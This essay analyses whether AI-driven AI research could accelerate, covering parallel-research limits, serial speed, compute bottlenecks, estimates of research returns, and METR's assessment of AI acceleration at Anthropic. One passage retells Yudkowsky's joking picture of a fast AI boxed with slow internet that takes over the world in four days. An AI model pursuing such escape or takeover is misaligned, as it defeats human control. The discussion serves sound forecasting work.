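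They also could not replace this sequence by trying everything at once. Even if each weight could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Trammell calculates that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored them all.

He therefore adds "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets researchers divide work, do it simultaneously and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would be one example, because the engineers could test many changes in it at once. Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

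Suppose a company has 1,000 automated researchers and tools that can coordinate 8,000. The number of researchers doubles every month, while the number the tools can coordinate doubles every three months. The tools become the limit after four and a half months. After nine months, the company has 512,000 researchers but can use only 64,000 of them productively.

The long-run outcome depends on how quickly the tools improve. If they keep up with the number of researchers, the standard prediction of an explosion holds. If they fall behind but still improve faster than technology as a whole, an explosion happens more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

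AI researchers might be much easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with everything the others know, and they can share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this, followed by a new limit. He also sees a drawback in the copies being so similar, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human teams, but AI teams are currently much less varied.

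Economists have long studied a simpler version of the problem. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) built a mathematical model for the US Air Force and recommended running competing projects in the early, cheaper stages of development. If each approach has an independent 20% chance of success, trying ten gives an 89% chance that at least one succeeds, and trying twenty gives 99%. The second ten cost as much as the first but add only ten percentage points. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) found that more approaches are worth trying when success is more valuable and each approach is less likely to work, and that a mixture of parallel and successive attempts earned more.

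This helps only when the alternatives are already known. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to tell when a crash programme could produce AGI, notes that money speeds up a project much less when its problems have to be solved in order or when test results come slowly.

None of this shows how low the limit is for AI research. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them, so history offers little evidence about what would happen with millions of researchers.

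### Why speed is worth more than numbers

Limits on parallel work make serial speed more valuable. When each step depends on the one before, a faster machine helps but extra copies don't. A researcher who works ten times as fast can also do ten separate jobs, one after another, in the time ten ordinary researchers would take. Yudkowsky compares this to computers, where a fast processor can do the work of several slow ones but the reverse isn't always true.

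He describes the resource of time as the chance for events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one statement every five seconds, their conversation would contain about 10^12 statements. An ordinary 2013 processor could carry out a hundred times as many sequential steps in one day, though each step does far less than a human sentence.

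He also cites Intel, which could have paid for more researchers but didn't try to produce new generations of chips twice as fast by doubling its research staff. Yudkowsky infers that the company expected its best future discoveries to depend on earlier ones. Similarly, his impression is that progress in science generally has not become much faster since 1970, even though the number of scientists has grown enormously. He admits that he knows most fields only from a distance.

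Yudkowsky's example from chess is easier to check. In 1999, Garry Kasparov played an internet game against a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with help from young chess stars. The team played much better than its strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which greatly weakens the example.

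Some of the causes he suggests for the poor returns to large numbers apply only to people. Human scientists have to put their thoughts into words, spend years in education and deal with bureaucracy. AI systems that could copy skills and thoughts directly might work together far better. If so, they would gain more from numbers than we do, and speed would have a smaller advantage over numbers.

Under the square rule in Steinhardt's analysis, a developer who gives up four fifths of total throughput can run a model 25 times as fast, with 1/125 as many copies. Suppose progress is proportional to the copies' speed times their number raised to a power λ, which is 1 if copies never interfere with one another and lower if they do. The trade then multiplies progress by 25/125^λ, so progress falls to a fifth if λ = 1 and more than doubles if λ = 0.5. Progress stays the same if λ = 2/3, a value at which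 doubling the number of copies without changing their speed raises progress by 59%.

So if doubling the number of copies adds less than that, the developer should prefer fewer and faster ones. The calculation assumes the square rule, which fails once chips spend much of their time communicating. Speed may also take more energy. *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* argues that getting the same result in half the time takes more than twice the energy. The calculation also leaves out waiting, so it applies best to work that is mostly thought, such as mathematics or programming.

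### Can fast thinkers get around the delays?

Those who expect a fast takeoff reply that fast thinkers could reduce the delays by choosing better experiments, learning more from small ones, and making each experiment quicker.

Choosing experiments well can save a lot of computing power. Suppose a researcher wants to find out at which of 1,024 learning rates training becomes unstable. Testing 1,023 of them at the same time gives the answer in the time one run takes. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes only ten runs, but they have to happen one after another. A mixed plan takes two rounds of 31 runs, or 62 runs. Researchers who think very fast lose almost no time planning between rounds, so they can use the plans that need fewer experiments, but they still have to wait for every round to finish.

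Yudkowsky considers the objection that fast minds would be limited by slow instruments. He replies that instruments have improved slowly partly because human brains were the main limit, so there was less reason to improve them. If instruments became the limit, investment would move to them. But he concedes that building better ones takes much longer than rewriting a program, so instruments could still delay a rapid takeoff.

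He imagines fast AI as a civilization locked in a box with slow internet access. It draws every conclusion it can from the data it has and looks for the quickest way to get better tools. The wait could seem endless to that civilization even if little time passed outside the box. In his joking example, a machine takes over the world in four days but complains that it had to wait twenty thousand subjective years for its custom-made proteins.

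As a possible shortcut, he suggested that if thought alone could predict protein structures, molecular nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) would probably follow very soon. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since solved much of the prediction problem, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed. This is only weak evidence against him, because he had a far more capable AI in mind. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, so even this success depended on many slow experiments.

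Yudkowsky expects larger gains from better algorithms than from faster hardware. Better algorithms can also reduce the number of steps a thought requires. Another objection is that the first advanced AI might be slow even on a large share of the world's computers. But such an AI would probably have poor algorithms, and so more room to improve them.

### How far can researchers economize on experiments?

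The gain from faster thinking depends on how well thought can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the usual formula, with equal weight on thought and computing power, a hundred times as much thought with the same chips raises research effort about thirtyfold if σ = 2, but less than twofold if σ = 0.5. When σ is below 1, even unlimited thought can't raise research effort past a fixed ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of how strongly AI research depends on having both thought and computing power.

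In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. If raw computing power is what matters, this gives a σ of 2.58, which means thought can readily replace it. But the largest models also grew, so each experiment near their size became more expensive relative to salaries. If the number of these experiments is what matters, the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that thought can't replace such experiments at all.

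The data aren't enough to tell which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments in advance, so they warn that their second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company whose research computing is a third of its training computing can run only a third of one full-sized experiment. If experiments a thousandth of the size predict the results equally well, it can run about 333 of them. Whitfill and Wu treat this advantage of smaller experiments as constant. If AI researchers kept learning to draw reliable conclusions from smaller and smaller experiments, the bottleneck would ease even under the pessimistic version.

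The NanoGPT speedrun gives some idea of what small experiments can achieve. Participants compete to train a language model with 124 million weights to a set level of error as fast as possible. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the time on eight H100 chips fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes in January 2025, and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. Testing an idea at this scale now takes about a nineteenth as long as it did at the start.

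In an April review of the speedrun's records, METR (2026) found deep ideas as well as routine adjustments. It lists the Muon optimizer, a new rule for updating weights, among the inventions that originated there. The Chinese company Moonshot AI later used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has about 8,000 times as many weights as the speedrun's model, so at least one important discovery carried over from a very cheap experiment to a very large model. The records don't show how many other ideas worked at small scale and then failed at a larger one.

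AI agents have so far beaten human records in this contest partly by running very many experiments. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which Codex and Claude Code made about 10,000 runs, using some 14,000 hours of chip time, on a version of the task that counts training steps. They beat the human record of 2,990 steps by 2%, reaching 2,930. They may have needed fewer runs than this, because the total covers several sessions that each beat the human record, and because the company was using otherwise idle chips, which gave the agents little reason to limit the number of runs. Still, the result is little evidence of whether agents could succeed with only a few experiments.

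In July, METR (2026) proposed a fairer comparison that counts the combined cost of AI use, experiments and human labour. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget above which people make more progress per dollar than AI agents. METR estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs $2,500 in human labour.

More direct tests are possible. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much their progress depends on computing power. Trammell suggests having larger and larger groups of agents work for a fixed period on a problem such as the speedrun, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Running the same agents at different speeds, with the number of experiments held constant, would measure the value of faster thinking itself.

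## Is AI research now accelerating itself?

AI is already speeding up AI research in at least one leading company. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved almost twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, mostly because of AI. It is less clear that the pace will keep rising. Without ever more people and chips, it will do so only if each improvement speeds up research enough to outweigh the greater difficulty of the next one.

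### What the loop needs

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, so progress has to come from better software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

If r = 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much work as the last (2^(1/2)). Twice as many AI researchers are available to do that work, so it takes 1.41/2, or 0.71, times as long. If r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work and therefore 1.35 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the differences soon become very large:

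| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 years |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The formula doesn't account for extra researchers getting in one another's way or waiting for experiments.

Ord points out that this kind of model describes a "labour explosion", because it adds workers without making any of them more intelligent. He treats it as a rough lower bound, since AI systems could also put some of their effort into making themselves more intelligent.

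### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Chalmers's proportionality thesis covers only half of this loop. It describes how much better more intelligent designers are at designing, but not how hard the next design will be. *Why AI may not foom* turns the thesis into an equation that gives steady exponential growth. This corresponds to r = 1, where each doubling takes twice as much design work as the last, and designers who are twice as capable finish it in the same time. The thesis implies acceleration only with a further assumption about difficulty.

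The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that assumption in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human general intelligence, but he finds the growth that is supposed to follow implausible. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the first fish are easy to catch and those that remain are deeper and shrewder. For example, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s.

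Thorstad argues that machines would face this decline too, because its main cause is that any sensible researcher makes the easiest discoveries first, leaving harder ones for later. He accepts that machines would avoid another cause, the years that people need to master a growing body of knowledge. Even a small decline in productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

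His example of computer chips, however, shows that falling productivity is compatible with acceleration. Between 1971 and 2014, chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years, while the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold. Annual research effort must therefore have risen about eighteenfold, or just over four doublings, while chips doubled about 21 times. If total effort grew at a similar rate, r was around 5. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, and nothing else had limited them, each doubling would have taken 0.57 times as long as the last. But they were people, so better chips did little to increase the amount of research.

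*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same distinction between work and time. Each improvement can take more work than the last but less time, if the capacity for work grows faster than the difficulty. Writing, printing and digital networks increased people's capacity by letting more of them contribute and by sparing them from repeating what others had done.

Thorstad makes a stronger case when he asks how long the growth could last. As a warning, he cites a 1960 model that predicted the world's population would become infinite in 2026, when in fact population growth slowed long before then. Similarly, r could be well above 1 today and drop below it as software approaches the best performance possible on given chips. He also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth. Neither point rules out a few years of acceleration, which would be enough for a fast takeoff but perhaps not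 for the enormous gains that Thorstad's opponents predict.

### Estimating r for AI software

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the return to research, r, by comparing the growth of training efficiency with the growth of research effort. It cites an earlier estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls to a third each year, which means efficiency triples. It assumes that research effort, which combines staff and computing power, also triples each year. Since the two grow at the same rate, r is about 1.

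This result is right at the dividing line, so small errors matter. Cunningham and colleagues also list other published estimates of yearly progress in efficiency. If effort triples each year, those estimates imply very different values of r:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 3.27 |
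| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| Pretraining, the estimate used | 3-fold | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The whole training process | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 0.92 |
| The whole training process, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 | 0.70 |

The growth of effort is also uncertain. Companies' staff numbers have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, but the companies don't publish how much they spend on each. If effort had only doubled each year, every value of r in the table would be about 1.6 times as high. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than before, recent progress represents a lower return on that effort.

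All these estimates also come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips, while r is supposed to describe research on fixed hardware. This may matter because methods have improved faster for large models than for small ones, as the first two rows show. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better methods help only up to a level set by the computing power available for training. Automated researchers might then invent excellent methods that nobody had enough chips to use. But researchers may have concentrated on methods for large models because they expected to have more chips each year. If the supply stopped growing, they might find more methods that suit the chips they had.

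### How strong is the loop today?

People still do much of the work in AI research, so doubling software efficiency doesn't yet double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and by how much more capable AI becomes when software becomes more efficient. If the product is above 1, AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

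They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score. On past trends, doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, research effort also has to double over those 4.5 points, so each point has to raise it by about 15%.

The observed figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers, but Anthropic's staff have since estimated that it makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by about 48%, less than the 100% needed for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to do so, though it appears to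 be getting stronger.

This conclusion depends heavily on r. If the tenfold estimate of yearly progress is right, the threshold falls to about 7% per point and the loop has already passed it. The 9% is also rough. Staff probably overestimate their gains, and people's work is only one part of research effort, so the true figure could be lower. The fourfold estimate was for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. An average since early 2025 also hides any recent rise, which would be the most important evidence of acceleration.

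Cunningham and colleagues also suggest another way to estimate the middle quantity. Older data imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI researchers of the same ability. The effect on total research effort then depends on what share of its research budget a company spends on running AI researchers, and nobody outside the companies knows the present share. It would have to be about half to reach the threshold if the figure is 30%, and even the whole budget would hardly be enough if it is 15%.

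Cunningham and colleagues' richer models show how AI research could accelerate temporarily, which they call a "growth spurt". As in Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only a part of training that uses half the computation, training can become at most twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most where a computer can quickly check the result, such as making existing code run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network.

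AI might also become much better at research on algorithms without becoming much better at other work, so efficiency could accelerate while the wider economy changed little. Economic feedback strengthens the loop, because more capable AI earns money that buys more chips and data, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback to be slower.

In a note on the paper, METR, where two of the nine economists work, calls these estimates "very loose" and a first draft. It also says the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming, so an extended and rapid acceleration remains possible. METR avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term in the note because people use it for very different things. Some apply it to any case where AI helps improve AI, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for AI that improves itself without people.

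### Speed on a single task

The largest speed-ups that companies report are for single tasks. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster without changing the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

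The figure of 52 measures how fast the finished code runs, not how fast Claude does research. Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Code that a company has already optimized leaves much less. AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini shortened training by only 1%. The rise from 3 to 52 is still good evidence that Claude has become much better at this kind of task.

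Claude has also done a longer project with little human direction. Anthropic gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers working for about a week closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. If the two researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents worked ten times as many hours. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

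Choosing what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, with access to how each session ended, judged the suggestions. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

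### From tasks to daily work

Doing some tasks faster speeds up a company only if the rest of the work keeps up. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity, not quality. It also reports that people can't review code as fast as Claude now writes it, so review has become a bottleneck.

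Even so, an eightfold rise in code may be evidence about the rest of engineers' work. Suppose engineers once spent half their time on code, and each unit of progress takes a fixed amount of code and other work. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding would then only double their rate of progress, and so their output of code. An eightfold rise must therefore mean either that AI is also speeding up the other work, or that engineers are using much more code for each unit of progress. Thomas Kwa uses a model of this kind to estimate how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, but he says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

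In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, the framing of its questions, and the general difficulty of getting accurate answers about productivity. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it can do all of the research by itself.

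### The pace of the whole programme

Before METR's assessment, the evidence that AI progress had sped up overall was weak. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much. He thought the clearest sign of an acceleration would be an upward bend in benchmark results.

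METR then reported such a bend after studying Anthropic for 11 weeks with access to confidential research, staff and unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that training compute was not the cause, because compute growth had not sped up. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it considers this figure uncertain.

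The 1.9 is much smaller than most of the other figures from Anthropic:

| What sped up | By how much | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| A small training program that Mythos Preview rewrote | 52 times | Anthropic's test |
| Lines of code added per engineer | 8 times | Anthropic's records |
| Staff output with Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 4 times | Staff estimates |
| Staff output with the best internal model, autumn 2026 | 12 times | Staff estimates reported by METR |
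| Growth of the capability index | 1.9 times | METR's analysis |

The last two rows may be consistent. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster software must improve to double the overall pace. Capability grows through better software and more training compute. If each supplies half the growth and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

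Better software depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't change, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. The easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra guesses that the gain in labour must now be about tenfold. This is close to what the staff say, but it depends on her assumptions about how labour and computing power combine, and data on past spending haven't settled how they do. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

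Anthropic has not claimed a doubling. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which it defines as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. In a filing for its sale of shares in early November, it said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra believes Anthropic has already met it. METR's central figures fall slightly short. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

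A doubled pace could also be temporary. If AI made researchers ten times as productive and then stopped improving, progress would jump at first, then slow as discoveries got harder. Suppose r is 1 and efficiency used to triple each year because research effort tripled too. For efficiency to keep growing twice as fast, or ninefold a year, effort would also have to grow ninefold a year. If the effort from people and chips kept tripling, the factor by which AI multiplies that effort would also have to triple every year to hold the new pace, and grow faster still to keep raising it.

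Staff estimates have grown about that fast. They were fourfold with Mythos Preview in March, about sixfold with the later Mythos 5, and twelvefold with the best internal model by autumn. If these estimates are right and labour makes up all of research effort, the rise from sixfold to twelvefold would pass the 15% threshold only if the best internal model scored less than about 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5. If labour counts for half, as in Cotra's calculation, the limit is about 2.3 points. The estimates come from informal polls and interviews, and are too rough to support such a fine distinction.

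METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. The gains so far have come mostly from people using AI as an assistant, so no one has yet tested what happens when AI does all the research.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A company's own index may also rise faster than its models' general ability if the company trains them harder on the skills the index measures. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing,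 how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and AI labour, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. Those figures would let economists calculate r and the strength of the loop with far fewer assumptions.
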